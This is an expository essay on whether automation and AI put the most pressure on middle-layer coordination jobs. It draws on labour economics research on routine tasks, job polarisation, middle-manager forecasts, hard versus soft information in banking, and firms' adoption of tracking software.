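# Automation and the middle layer of white-collar work: why coordination roles may face the greatest pressure

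## What the middle layer is and why automation might remove it

The middle layer of an organisation consists of the jobs between the people who do its core work and the people who set its direction. It includes project managers, schedulers and department managers. Most of them hold coordination roles, jobs whose main task is to make other people's work fit together. For example, a hospital coordinator makes sure that a ward has enough nurses to treat its patients on Sunday.

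Writers on management have predicted since the 1950s that computers would thin this layer out. Drucker (1988), in *The Coming of the New Organization*, argued that whole layers of managers neither decide nor lead and serve mainly as "relays" for information. He expected that within 20 years the typical large business would have fewer than half as many levels of management and at most a third as many managers. Dorsey and Botha, in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, make much the same argument about AI. Jack Dorsey runs the payments company Block, which plans to do without a permanent middle layer. Munis (2026) reported that the essay came out weeks after he had cut Block's staff by 40%.

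### Two meanings of "middle"

Economists who study automation often use "the middle" to mean the middle of the pay scale. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median American worker earned $50,980 in May 2025. Bookkeeping clerks earned almost exactly that, and secretaries and administrative assistants earned a little less. Economists define job polarisation as the growth of high-wage and low-wage employment relative to middle-wage employment, and clerical jobs like these are a large part of the middle-wage group they have in mind.

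Management writers use "the middle layer" to mean the middle of the hierarchy, where people earn a good deal more than the national median. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Project Management Specialists* page puts the occupation's median pay at $102,320, twice the national figure. The lowest-paid tenth earn up to $61,580. The bureau gives a median of $114,130 for administrative services managers, who run a department's support functions.

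A few jobs combine coordination work with mid-range pay. Production, planning and expediting clerks coordinate work by setting workers' schedules, reporting on progress and following up with suppliers. There are about 392,000 of them in the United States, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Material Recording Clerks* page gives their median pay as $59,650. First-line supervisors of office staff are a less clear case because their median pay, $69,500 according to O*NET's *National Wages*, is more than a third above the national median.

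| Occupation (US) | Median pay, May 2025 | Middle of the pay scale | Middle of the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | $48,310 | yes | no |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | $50,670 | yes | no |
| Production, planning and expediting clerks | $59,650 | yes | yes |
| First-line supervisors of office staff | $69,500 | roughly | yes |
| Project management specialists | $102,320 | no | yes |
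| Administrative services managers | $114,130 | no | yes |

Mixing up clerical and coordination jobs leads to bad inferences. Computers displaced bookkeepers, but that is weak evidence about project managers, who do different work for twice the pay. The Bureau expects office and administrative support jobs to decline between 2025 and 2035, but project management jobs to grow by 7%, against 3% for all occupations. The growth forecast rests partly on a rising number of complicated IT projects, so it is a poor test of whether software can do the coordinating.

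### One week, five functions

In a hypothetical but ordinary week, a project manager is replacing a hospital's billing system. On Monday she asks six people how far they have got, summarizes their answers in a one-page report for her department head, and tells the team what the head has decided about the deadline. On Tuesday she moves two engineers onto data transfer and reschedules testing around a holiday. On Wednesday a supplier announces a three-week delay. The hospital refuses to move the launch, so she gets both sides on a call and they agree to launch without one feature. On Thursday she checks spending and milestones against the plan. On Friday she spends an hour with a junior analyst whose first client meeting went badly, then interviews a candidate.

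Five functions describe the work of the middle layer fairly well. They are collecting and passing on information, scheduling and allocating, resolving exceptions (problems that the plan did not foresee), monitoring, and developing people. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists nineteen tasks for project managers. About six of them are mainly collecting and passing on information, such as requesting updates, reporting status, distributing documents, and running meetings. Five are scheduling and allocating, three are resolving exceptions, three are monitoring, and two, recruiting and giving feedback on performance, concern people. Some tasks could fit in another category. Negotiating with a supplier for materials, for example, is allocation when it is planned, but resolving an exception when an unforeseen problem makes it necessary. The count also doesn't measure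 time, since one task may take ten minutes and another two days.

The functions also overlap in practice. The project manager knew the analyst was struggling from how he answered on Monday, when she had asked only for a progress update.

### Span, layers and managerial intensity

Claims that a firm has "fewer managers" or has become "flatter" can refer to different quantities. Span of control is the number of people who report directly to one manager. A management layer is one level of managers in a chain of command. Managerial intensity is managers as a share of all employees.

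Gulati, Marchetti and Puranam (2026), in *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, use two ten-person firms to show that managerial intensity and the number of management layers can vary separately. In a version of their example, the flat firm has a chief, four managers who report to her, and five workers who report to those managers. One manager has two workers and the others have one each. In the tall firm, two department heads report to the chief, each head has one supervisor, and the two supervisors share the five workers. Both firms have five managers among ten people, so managerial intensity is 50% in each, which is unrealistically high but keeps the example small. The flat firm has two management layers, counting the chief, and the tall firm has three.

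Span is harder to measure. Everyone except the chief reports to exactly one manager, so a firm with *n* employees and *m* managers has *n* − 1 reporting lines and a plain average span of (*n* − 1)/*m*, which is 9/5, or 1.8, in both firms. Researchers, however, usually average within each level first and then across levels, which gives (4 + 1.25)/2, or about 2.6, for the flat firm and (2 + 1 + 2.5)/3, or about 1.8, for the tall one. The same ten people can therefore look more or less closely managed depending on the method. A firm can also remove a layer without losing any managers by having the supervisors report straight to the chief.

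Who counts as a manager matters just as much. Gulati and colleagues exclude first-line supervisors. Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, estimate that the average US public firm has ten layers, but they infer these layers from job moves in online résumés and include ranks of staff who manage nobody. Older research was even less precise. Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, reviewed seven studies that found or implied a fall in the number of middle managers, and only one defined the term.

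### Automating a task and removing a job

A job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine can take over one task without eliminating the job. Measures of "exposure" estimate how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) points out that these measures alone do not establish that a firm will adopt the technology or that anyone will lose a job. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that labour markets price jobs rather than tasks, so the effect of AI depends on how costly it is to separate a job's tasks. As *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) summarises the idea, AI can take one task out of a weak bundle and leave a narrower human job. When the tasks depend strongly on one another, the job can stay whole.

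Princeton's notes on a talk by Garicano list three things that make a bundle strong: the need to synchronise actions, knowledge that spills over from one task to another, and outcomes that an employer can only measure jointly. The notes give the example of radiology, which is hiring at record levels even though the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that machines would displace radiologists. Machines have not displaced them because the job also involves talking to patients, consulting surgeons and deciding hard cases. Some of the same things hold the hospital project together. Monday's updates inform Friday's coaching, and if the launch fails, it will be hard to tell whether the schedule or the deal with the supplier was at fault.

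Still, posts can disappear without any job being fully automated. Suppose a firm employs five project managers and each spends two days a week relaying information. If software takes that over, it frees ten working days a week, or two full posts. The firm could keep three managers and spread the projects among them, or keep all five and take on more projects. It could also hand the managers' remaining work to engineers and department heads and employ no project managers. Spreading the projects only works if one person can take over another's project without losing too much context, and AI may also change how much is lost. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that AI can cause tasks to be regrouped into different jobs just by reducing such losses, without automating any of the tasks. He also finds that bundling can preserve a top job while eliminating the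 less expert role that used to do the automated task. By that logic, a firm might keep a department manager but cut the assistant who compiled her reports.

The kind of AI matters here. Generative AI produces text, images or code on request, using patterns learned from very large collections of them. It can turn a transcript of Monday's call into a status report. An AI agent carries out a task of many steps with little human direction. It could ask the six people for updates, compare their answers with the plan, redraw the schedule and send the report. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models work as a sequence of steps and finds that the benefit of automating one step depends on whether AI can run the adjacent steps in the same block. If a person has to check the output between every two steps, much of the saving is lost. Gains in the model therefore come late and in jumps, once the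 AI is good enough to run a long chain.

### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting the greatest pressure in the middle layer runs as follows:

1. Much of the middle layer's time goes to relaying information.
2. Technology that records work in a common form relays that information more cheaply.
3. What remains of the job does not justify the post.
4. The gains go to the people above and below, and to very large and very small organisations.

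Any of these could be true while the next one is false, and they call for different evidence.

Testing the claim about time requires records of what managers do, such as diaries, calendars or message logs, sorted by function. The available surveys don't sort time this way. McKinsey's *Stop wasting your most precious resource* (2023) asked 706 middle managers, who reported spending 31% of their time on their own work (analysing data, for example), 28% on managing people, 23% on strategy and 18% on administration. Fortune (2025) reported a Deloitte survey of nearly 10,000 business and human-resources leaders, in which managers spent nearly 40% of the day on last-minute problems and administration and only 13% on developing employees. Neither survey has a category for relaying information, and a status meeting might count as strategy, administration or managing people. Relaying could take less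 than a day a week, too little to threaten most posts, if it all falls within McKinsey's 18% for administration, or as much as half the job if it is spread across every category. McKinsey also included only managers who manage other managers, which excludes a project manager with a team of engineers. The rest of the argument depends on the claim about time, which is plausible but not measured by these surveys.

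The effect of making information easier to relay is simpler to study, because firms adopt the technology at different times and researchers can compare them. Gulati and colleagues did this for 3,017 US public firms between 2010 and 2019, using the adoption of tools such as Jira, which show everyone on a team who is doing what. After adoption, managerial intensity fell by about 3% from its earlier level. This could mean that staff needed less supervision or that each manager could supervise more people. To distinguish between the two, the researchers examined job advertisements and found that adopters asked non-managers 5–7% more often for skills suited to working without close direction. This suggests that staff needed less supervision, which is the explanation on which the argument depends. But the fall was small, and the data end before generative AI.

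Advocates and sceptics disagree mainly about whether the rest of the job justifies keeping the post. Dorsey and Botha accept that some of the work remains, but they would remove the separate post by giving other people temporary authority over problems that cut across teams and leaving the coaching of staff to "player-coaches" who also build products. Pinsonneault and Kraemer describe an opposing school of researchers, who hold that other work, especially decision-making, quickly fills the time that computers free. Testing these views would require tracking posts for several years after a firm automates its reporting, to see whether it closes them, merges them or gives them new duties. It would also need to count new posts, because technology creates tasks for workers that can offset the ones it takes away (*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, 2025).

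The last premise contains two claims. The first is about people inside a firm, and data on pay and employment by layer in firms that adopt AI would bear on it. The second is about firms, and could be tested by checking whether employment and output shift towards the largest and smallest ones. Both claims could be false even if the middle layer shrinks, since the savings might go to customers as lower prices or to shareholders as profit. Earlier forecasters also did not agree that the people below would gain. In the forecast that Pinsonneault and Kraemer summarise, the organisation comes to resemble an hourglass, and most of the remaining middle managers move into its lower half, where their work becomes more routine.

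## How computers reduced routine office work

Office computers are the longest historical test of whether machines can replace people who handle information. Secretaries, typists and other front-office staff fell from 5.8% of US jobs in 1990 to 2.2% in 2024 (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024, *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*). Back-office clerks, who process bills and financial records, fell from 2% to 1.1%. The number of managers grew over the same period, although forecasters had expected computers to reduce their numbers too.

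### The routine-task model

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) offered the explanation on which much later research builds. They treated a job as a series of tasks, such as doing a calculation, passing on information or sorting out a discrepancy, and asked which of these a computer could perform. Computers of that period followed instructions that a programmer had written in advance, so they could do routine tasks, meaning those that follow rules explicit enough to program.

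How hard a task is for people doesn't determine whether it is routine. Adding up a thousand figures is tedious for a person but simple to program. Most adults can read scrawled handwriting on a cheque, yet in 2003 nobody could write down the rules for doing it. To explain the difficulty, Autor and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell."

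They also separate manual tasks from cognitive ones, which gives four groups with different prospects.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace much of the labour. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing others. Computers make the labour more productive. |
| Manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace much of the labour. | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers have little effect. |

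In the model, the falling price of computing leads firms to buy computers for routine tasks that they used to pay people to do. Cheap routine work makes some of the remaining human work more valuable. A lawyer can write a better brief after a full search of earlier cases, and a manager can make better decisions with up-to-date market information.

With simpler letters than the original, the main equation is:

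*Q* = (*R* + *C*)¹⁻ᵝ × *N*ᵝ

*Q* is output, *R* is routine work by people, *C* is work by computers and *N* is non-routine work by people. β is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much non-routine work matters in production. The plus sign means a firm can replace a unit of people's routine work with a unit of computer work without losing output. Because routine and non-routine work are multiplied together, the firm needs both, and more of one raises the value of an extra unit of the other.

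Once firms use computers, the pay for a unit of routine work equals the price of the computing that could replace it, because no firm would pay more. Pay for non-routine work rises as computing gets cheaper, because each person doing it has more routine output to work with.

A made-up example shows how this affects a bookkeeping clerk. If β is one half, output is the square root of (*R* + *C*) × *N*. Assume that each unit of either kind of work pays 50 cents. In a week the clerk can do 2,000 units of routine work, such as posting entries to a ledger, or 800 units of non-routine work, such as settling disputed invoices with customers. She would earn $1,000 from ledgers or $400 from disputes, so she chooses ledger work.

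Then the price of computing halves, and pay for routine work falls with it to 25 cents a unit. Firms now use four times as much routine input for each unit of non-routine work, which doubles the pay for non-routine work to $1. The clerk would earn $500 from ledgers or $800 from disputes, so she moves to disputes and computers take over her ledgers.

Before computing got cheaper, she and two colleagues each earned $1,000 a week keeping ledgers. She now earns $200 less, even though she took her best option. One colleague, who can do 1,600 units of non-routine work, now earns $1,600 settling disputes. The other, who can do only 400 units, still keeps ledgers, but for $500.

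The model is optimistic in one respect, because everyone in it finds work and changes tasks without difficulty. A real clerk might need training, or learn that her employer already has enough people to settle disputes.

A job's tasks can also change while its title stays the same. The US Department of Labor's careers handbook for 1976 described secretaries as people who typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. By 2000 it listed training new staff and doing research on the internet, and noted that secretaries had taken on duties once reserved for managers and professionals. Autor and colleagues found this kind of change across many occupations, with the largest shifts towards non-routine cognitive tasks in those where computer use grew most.

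The researchers list "managing others" among the tasks that computers make more productive, but they also observe that computers had already replaced some of the coordinating and communicating done by bookkeepers and telephone operators. These observations are consistent because a telephone operator connects callers by a fixed procedure, while a manager who talks a supplier and a customer into a compromise has no procedure to follow. The model's prediction for a coordination role therefore depends on how much of the coordinating follows explicit rules.

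### Evidence from industries, places and recessions

Autor and colleagues tested the model on American jobs between 1960 and 1998. Labor Department examiners had scored thousands of occupations on measures such as how much directing and planning they involved. The researchers combined these scores with data on how many people held each job, and expressed the results as percentiles of the 1960 distribution. Between 1970 and 1998, the average score rose by 11.5 percentile points for directing, controlling and planning, and by 6.8 for analytical tasks. It fell by 8.7 points for routine cognitive tasks and by 4.3 for routine manual tasks.

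Industries with more routine work in 1960 later adopted more computers. For each additional 10 percentage points in an industry's routine share of tasks in 1960, the share of its workers using a computer in 1997 was about 13 points higher. But the routine share accounted for only a tenth of the variation in adoption between industries.

The timing is better evidence. In the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, the industries that computerised most generally moved furthest from routine tasks. The researchers found no significant link in the 1960s, before most firms had computers, which makes an older trend a less likely explanation. But firms often choose their computers and reorganise their jobs at the same time, so these comparisons can't establish exactly how much of the change computers caused.

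Later research used the model to explain job polarisation. Middle-wage clerical and factory jobs are largely routine, while higher-paid professional work and lower-paid cleaning or care work are harder to program.

In *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs*, Autor and Dorn (2013) looked for polarisation in 722 local labour markets between 1980 and 2005. Places that started with more routine jobs adopted computers faster and moved more of their less educated workers into services such as cleaning, catering and care. Nationally, the share of working hours in these service jobs rose by 30%. Comparing places is useful because a national trend, such as an ageing population, affects all of them and is therefore less likely to explain the differences between them.

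*Explaining Job Polarization* (Goos, Manning and Salomons, 2014) found a similar pattern in 16 Western European countries between 1993 and 2010. Middle-paid occupations' share of employment fell by 9.3 percentage points, while the share of the highest-paid occupations rose by 5.6 points and that of the lowest-paid by 3.7. Firms had also been moving some routine work to countries with lower wages, but the paper concluded that technology mattered much more.

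Computing got steadily cheaper, but Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that nearly all the loss of routine jobs in the United States since the mid-1980s happened around recessions. The jobs did not return when output recovered. One plausible reason for this timing is that firms can put off an unpleasant reorganisation while business is good. If so, a few years of steady employment are weak evidence that a type of job is safe from a technology that firms have already bought.

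The decline was still slow. Front-office jobs' share of employment fell from 5.8% to 2.2%, or just under 3% a year. Deming and colleagues measured how much the mix of American occupations changed in each decade since 1880 and found that it changed least from 1990 to 2017, despite the personal computer and the internet. The movement of workers out of farming had been much more disruptive.

### Where the workers went

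To find out what happened to routine workers, researchers need to follow the same people for years. *Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?* (Cortes, 2016) did this with the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households. An earlier version, *Where Have the Routine Workers Gone?* (Cortes, 2012), reports detailed results for 1976 to 2007. Its routine group includes craftsmen, machine operators, labourers and foremen as well as clerical and sales workers.

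Most routine workers stayed in routine jobs, at least in the short run. Before 1991, about 10% moved into professional or managerial work within two years, and 2% moved into service jobs. After 1991, the figures were 13% and 3%. More people moved up than down, although there were also many more professional and managerial jobs to move into.

Cortes estimated routine workers' ability from their pay, after allowing for other influences on it, and ranked them accordingly. The ablest were the most likely to move up into professional or managerial work, and the least able were the most likely to move down into service work. The three bookkeepers in the example divided in roughly the same way, except that the example has no service jobs.

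| Move out of routine work | Pay growth over 2 years, compared with people who stayed | Pay growth over 10 years, compared with people who stayed |
|---|---|---|
| To professional or managerial work | 6–12% higher | 14–16% higher |
| To service work | about 14% lower | 5–12% higher |

Even people who moved into low-paid service jobs came out ahead in the long run, partly because pay in routine jobs did so badly. But these comparisons include only people who were working in both years, and those who left routine work may have differed from those who stayed in ways that the estimates miss. Cortes's later summary, *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs*, describes the pay result as one about men, so it is weaker evidence about secretaries and typists, many of whom were women.

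Outcomes look worse in research on whole demographic groups. Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu found in *Disappearing Routine Jobs* that a few groups account for most of the decline in routine employment. These groups, prominently men with little education and women with intermediate education, also account for a substantial part of the rise in people without work and in low-wage service employment.

These results are consistent with each other if much of the harm was to people who never got a routine job. *The Micro and Macro of Job Polarization* (Cortes, Nekarda and colleagues, 2013) used data on monthly movements into and out of work and found that the decline in routine employment came largely from fewer people without jobs entering routine work and more routine workers leaving the labour force. Changes among the young mattered most. A secretary who already had a post could often keep it or move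 to a better job. Someone with the same schooling twenty years later might find no such post to apply for, and counts of displaced secretaries would not include her because she had never been one.

### Disputes over wages and polarisation

*Don't Blame the Robots* (Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt, 2013) makes the sharpest criticism of the routine-task account, arguing that it cannot explain the growth of wage inequality in the United States. Rising demand for an occupation should normally raise its relative pay, but the paper finds little connection between the two. Low-paid service jobs, for example, expanded in the 2000s without a matching improvement in pay. The paper also points out that most of the growth in inequality occurred between people in the same occupation, and that middle-wage occupations had been losing their share of employment since the 1950s, well before most offices had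 computers.

A good reply to the argument about occupational pay is that an occupation's average wage depends on who works in it as well as on what the work is worth. If the least productive clerks leave, the average clerk's wage goes up even if nobody gets a rise. Cortes dealt with this by tracking how each person's pay changed while they stayed in the same type of job. By this measure, pay in routine work fell by 17% relative to service work between 1976 and the mid-2000s, and pay in professional and managerial work rose by 25%. Both changes are in the direction the model predicts.

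The criticism about inequality within occupations is harder to answer. Two accountants may do somewhat different tasks, which occupational data don't show, but these differences would have to be very large to account for most of the rise in inequality. Autor does not treat the model as a complete theory. His review of four decades of research, *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* (Autor, 2022), presents it as one of four distinct accounts of technology and inequality. Even if the model explains inequality poorly, its claim that computers replaced typists could still be correct.

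Polarisation may also have ended. Deming and colleagues found strong polarisation between 2000 and 2010 and a weaker form of it up to 2016. Between 2016 and 2022, low- and middle-paid occupations each lost about 2 percentage points of employment, while high-paid occupations gained slightly more than 4. The researchers found similar results in survey data through 2024 and kept the conclusion in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025).

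The pandemic complicates this finding, because employment in catering and personal care collapsed in 2020 and had only partly recovered by 2024. However, growth in low-paid services had already stalled in the early 2010s. Deming and colleagues think rising wages for this work are a more direct cause than technology.

Job growth only in high-paid occupations is consistent with the 2003 model, which predicts more non-routine cognitive work and makes few predictions about cleaning or catering. It is evidence against the later claim that computers shift employment towards both high-paid and low-paid work. The change hurts middle-wage workers because their own occupations are still shrinking and low-paid services no longer take in as many of the people who leave.

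The decline in clerical work has also sped up. Office and administrative support lost 12% of its share of US employment in the decade to 2012 and 22% in the decade to 2022. Generative AI can have contributed almost nothing to this, because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022.

### The forecast about middle managers

In 1958, when large companies were installing their first computers, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted in the *Harvard Business Review* that by the late 1980s computers and mathematical methods of management would shrink middle management and let top managers take back more of the planning. They also expected many of the remaining middle jobs to lose status and pay, because programs would set out how to do them.

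Research over the following decades did not settle whether they were right. *Middle Management Downsizing*, published in *Management Science* in 1997, observes that nearly all of the thousand largest US companies claimed to have downsized since the early 1980s, and that many people attributed this to computers. Yet earlier research had indicated that computers increased middle management. Pinsonneault and Kraemer suggested that the result depends on who makes decisions about computing and the organisation. Top managers can use computers to cut middle management when they make these decisions, while middle managers are more likely to use computers to expand their own departments when the decisions are theirs.

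The national figures go against the forecast. Autor and colleagues' scores show that between 1980 and 1998 the average American job rose from the 53rd to the 62nd percentile for directing, controlling and planning, and fell from the 52nd to the 44th for routine cognitive tasks. Deming and colleagues counted four million more managers and 3.5 million more people in business and financial jobs between 2013 and 2023. Managers accounted for roughly one in five of the approximately 19 million jobs the economy added. The number of secretaries and administrative assistants fell by nearly half a million over about the same decade.

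Some of the growth in managers is probably only a change of title. A firm may now call its office supervisor a manager, for example. No available estimate shows how common this is. Even if every lost secretarial job had been retitled "manager", that would account for only an eighth of the increase, but retitled supervisors could account for more.

Deming and colleagues argue that the work also differs. Official descriptions of office supervisors emphasise monitoring staff and procedures, while those of managers are more likely to emphasise analysis, strategy and decisions. About two-thirds of people in management and business jobs have a four-year degree, compared with less than a third in sales and administrative support. This education gap shows that managers differ from clerks in more than title, but it is less useful for distinguishing managers from supervisors, who may also have degrees.

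The routine-task model explains more. It distinguishes tasks that follow explicit rules, such as typing a letter, from those that don't, such as deciding what to do about a late supplier. Cheaper information would reduce the need for typists and make each manager's decisions more valuable. In the 1990s, in industries where computer use had grown by an extra 10 percentage points, directing, controlling and planning tasks rose by about 1.5 percentile points a decade more than in other industries, while routine cognitive tasks fell by about 1.8 points more.

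The evidence that computers replaced clerical labour is stronger than the evidence that they created managerial jobs. When Autor and colleagues tried a broader measure of interactive tasks, they found that industries which later computerised were already moving towards such tasks in the 1960s. Computers can't have started that trend, though they may have strengthened it. Growing firms, new products and a more educated workforce could also have increased the demand for managers.

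Deming and colleagues report that the rapid growth in management and business jobs is concentrated in occupations such as science and engineering managers, management analysts and other business operations specialists. Many of these workers have technical knowledge that a general coordinator lacks. Their numbers could grow even while firms needed fewer managers to collect reports and pass on instructions.

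Occupational surveys also don't record where a manager sits in the hierarchy. The four million could include a restaurant manager who reports directly to the owner. If a large company removed a layer of regional managers while new firms hired managers of their own, the national total could rise even as the large company lost its middle layer. Testing the forecast properly therefore requires studies of layers inside firms. The prediction about status is also hard to check. The 25% rise in relative pay that Cortes found doesn't support it, but that figure combines managers with professionals such as engineers and lawyers.

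Autor and colleagues note that the machines that came before computers greatly increased the demand for people to process information, so clerical employment rose rapidly in the nineteenth century. It was still rising between 1940 and 1970. Computers also increased the amount of information to process, but unlike those machines, they could do much of the processing.

Deming and colleagues describe administrative support as work that reduces friction in communication and coordination, both within the firm and with its customers. By that description, the history of clerical work partly supports the argument about the middle layer. Because of computers, firms employed fewer people to keep and pass on information. But those people mostly held support jobs with middling pay, and the managers they supported kept their jobs or grew in number.

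In the routine-task model, computers' need for explicit rules protected managers from automation. Autor and colleagues wrote in 2003 that this need limited computers "at present", and mentioned pattern-recognition programs as a technology still under development. Modern AI systems learn from examples, so they can often do tasks for which nobody has written rules, including some of the reporting that project managers do.

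## How standardised information replaces people who relay it

A project manager may spend Monday asking six people about their progress. Software could make that work unnecessary without automating any decisions, provided people record their progress in a common form. An engineer who finishes transferring a batch of patient accounts marks the task as done in a program such as Jira, instead of waiting for someone to ask. Every task has an owner, a due date and one of a few fixed statuses, so the department head and the testing team can open a page on Monday morning and see what is late. They no longer need the project manager to collect and translate the updates, though they may need her for other things.

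Putting information into a common form is difficult because people use the same words to mean different things. Suppose two engineers both say their work is "nearly there". The project manager knows from experience that one means Tuesday and the other means the end of the month, and she allows for this in her report. A department head who reads the same words on a screen can't make that adjustment. A status of "done" can replace the project manager's interpretation only if everyone uses it in the same way.

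### Hard and soft information

Economists who study banking call the two kinds of update hard and soft information. Hard information can be recorded so that anyone can read it without its context, while soft information depends on the person who gathered it. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, describe the difference as a matter of degree. Hard information is nearly always numerical, but putting a number on something doesn't make it hard. If a loan officer rates a borrower's honesty as 3 out of 5, the rating is still soft unless every other officer means the same thing by a 3.

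People also tend to gather soft information before they know what it is for. The project manager was only asking for progress updates when she noticed that an analyst was struggling, and a form for collecting those updates would probably have had no box for that.

One person can collect hard information and another can use it to make a decision, even if they never meet. American merchants needed this in the nineteenth century, when better transport and communications let them sell on credit to customers they didn't know. Credit agencies asked merchants, lawyers and bankers in each town about local firms, then reduced the answers to two ratings, one for wealth and one for ability and willingness to pay. A distant merchant could use the ratings without knowing the customer or the informant.

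In this case, standardising information at first created work for intermediaries, because the agencies opened offices in major cities to collect the information for the new ratings. The ratings also left out useful information. Subscribers could pay extra to visit an office and read the full report on a customer, and Liberti and Petersen note that these reports predicted business failures better than the published ratings.

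### What credit scores did to the loan officer

Lending to small businesses used to depend on loan officers who had known their borrowers for years. An officer judged the owner's honesty and competence, then approved the loan or recommended it to a superior. A credit score replaces part of that judgement with a fixed formula. The lender adds up a few weighted measures, such as the borrower's record of paying on time, and approves the loan if the total is high enough.

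Stein (2002), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, explains why this matters for how a bank is organised. He imagines a loan officer in Little Rock. If the officer runs a small independent bank, he knows he will have money to lend, so he has good reason to study local businesses. If he works for a large bank, headquarters may decide that prospects are better in Tulsa and send the money there. He can't prove to headquarters that the owner of a Little Rock firm is honest and hardworking, so his research is wasted and he does less of it next time.

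A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how researching applicants can raise a bank's earnings. Each town has two applicants and enough money for two loans, and each applicant is equally likely to be good or bad. A good applicant earns the bank $10,000 on one loan and $16,000 on two. A bad applicant earns it $2,000 on one loan. An officer who can't tell them apart makes one loan to each and earns $12,000 on average. An officer who has researched them makes both loans to the good applicant when only one is good, which raises the average to $14,000.

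Two independent banks with well-informed officers therefore earn $28,000 between them. If they merged and headquarters knew everything the officers knew, it could also move money between the towns, and the average total would rise to $29,000. But if the merger led both officers to stop doing research and headquarters knew nothing, the total would fall to $24,000, so the merger risks losing $4,000 to gain $1,000. The contrast is less stark in the full model because headquarters can gather some rough information of its own.

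With hard information, an officer can document that his applicants are good and so can win more money for his town. He may therefore work even harder in a large bank than in a small one. Stein concludes that soft information favours small firms and, among firms of a given size, those with fewer management layers, while hard information favours large hierarchies with several layers.

That conclusion complicates the argument about the middle layer. Standardised information reduces the need for people who relay messages, but it also makes tall organisations work better, because a message can pass through several layers without losing its meaning. A bank could employ fewer experienced loan officers and still add a layer of regional managers. Stein also expects line managers in hierarchies to write too many reports, because they use documentation to compete for money. Software that makes reports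 easier to write could make this worse.

The evidence from banks fits the theory fairly well. Liberti and Mian found that credit decisions at one large bank relied less on soft information when more levels of hierarchy separated the loan officer from the person approving the loan. The effect was weaker when the two dealt with each other in person. In other research that Liberti and Petersen review, large banks lent to more distant firms than small banks did and relied more on the post and the telephone.

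Borrowers and banks both gained from the change. Computers and less skilled staff could do work that had needed an experienced officer, and lenders could serve customers across the country. In a randomised trial of credit scores for small-business loans, Paravisini and Schoar found that credit committees spent less time on each file. Hard information also stays with the bank when an employee leaves. Drexler and Schoar found that after a loan officer left, that officer's borrowers were less likely to get new loans from the bank.

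Some borrowers lost out, because a sound business can have weak figures. Small firms sometimes lose their bank when it merges with another, although there is evidence that other small banks take them on. A fixed rule is also easier to manipulate than a person who knows the borrower. Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied a bank whose loan officers kept entering new figures into the scoring system until it approved the loan.

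The American mortgage market before the 2008 financial crisis had a subtler version of this problem. Lenders could sell a loan to investors more easily if the borrower's credit score was above 620. Among loans with little documentation, those just above 620 defaulted more often than those just below it, despite the slightly better scores. This was probably because lenders made less effort to look beyond the score when they expected to sell the loan.

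However, Liberti and Petersen cite several studies in which loan officers used their discretion without improving the bank's decisions. In one of these, Degryse and colleagues found that soft information helped predict defaults but the officers' discretionary choices did not. A bank that removed this discretion may have lost useful information without making worse loans.

Standardised project reports are probably easier to manipulate than credit scores, because the status of a late task usually comes from the person who is late, while a borrower's payment record comes largely from other lenders. Someone who knows that person can question the update, as the project manager does with her two engineers.

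### Capacity to supervise and need for supervision

If standardised information lets a firm manage with fewer managers, someone still has to make the decisions those managers used to make. Gulati and colleagues distinguish two effects of technology. It can increase managers' capacity to supervise, for example by showing them what each employee is doing. It can also reduce employees' need for supervision, for example by letting them see each other's work and resolve conflicts themselves.

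If a department has 40 staff who each need four hours of supervision a week, it needs 160 hours in total. If each manager can provide 20 hours a week, the department needs eight managers. The table shows two ways to reduce that number to five.

| | Supervision needed per week | Supervision each manager can provide | Managers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 160 hours | 20 hours | 8 |
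| Software raises managers' capacity | 160 hours | 32 hours' worth | 5 |
| Software lowers staff's need | 100 hours | 20 hours | 5 |

The number of managers is the same in both cases, but power moves in opposite directions. With monitoring software, managers still make all the decisions they made before, so each of the five now decides more than any of the eight did. With collaboration software, the staff settle 60 hours' worth of matters among themselves. Researchers therefore need evidence about who decides, as well as a count of managers.

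### What happened when firms adopted tracking software

Gulati and colleagues tried to provide both kinds of evidence in their study of 3,017 US public firms. They chose software that they expected to work mainly by reducing the need for supervision, and they describe it as something like Google Docs with dashboards. They counted a firm as an adopter from the first year it advertised a job that required Jira, Smartsheet or Clarizen. By this measure, the number of adopters grew from 106 in 2010 to 1,251 in 2019.

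The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at adopters with the change at similar firms that did not adopt the software. Suppose managers fall from 25% to 23.5% of staff at an adopter and from 25% to 24.3% at a similar firm over the same years. The researchers would attribute only the extra 0.8 percentage points to the software, because the other 0.7 would probably have happened anyway. The main comparison covered 622 adopters and 941 other firms, matched on size, age, profitability and number of business lines, for up to four years before and after adoption.

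Managerial intensity fell by 0.81 percentage points after adoption. Managers made up 25.2% of staff on average, so this is a relative fall of 3.2%. A firm with 1,000 employees would have about 244 managers instead of 252.

Managers' share of employees seems to have fallen mainly because adopters grew without hiring managers at the same pace, though more managers also left these firms. Compared with similar firms, adopters increased their number of managers by about 4% after adoption and their number of other employees by about 20%. The share fell more in services (1.3 percentage points) than in manufacturing (0.5).

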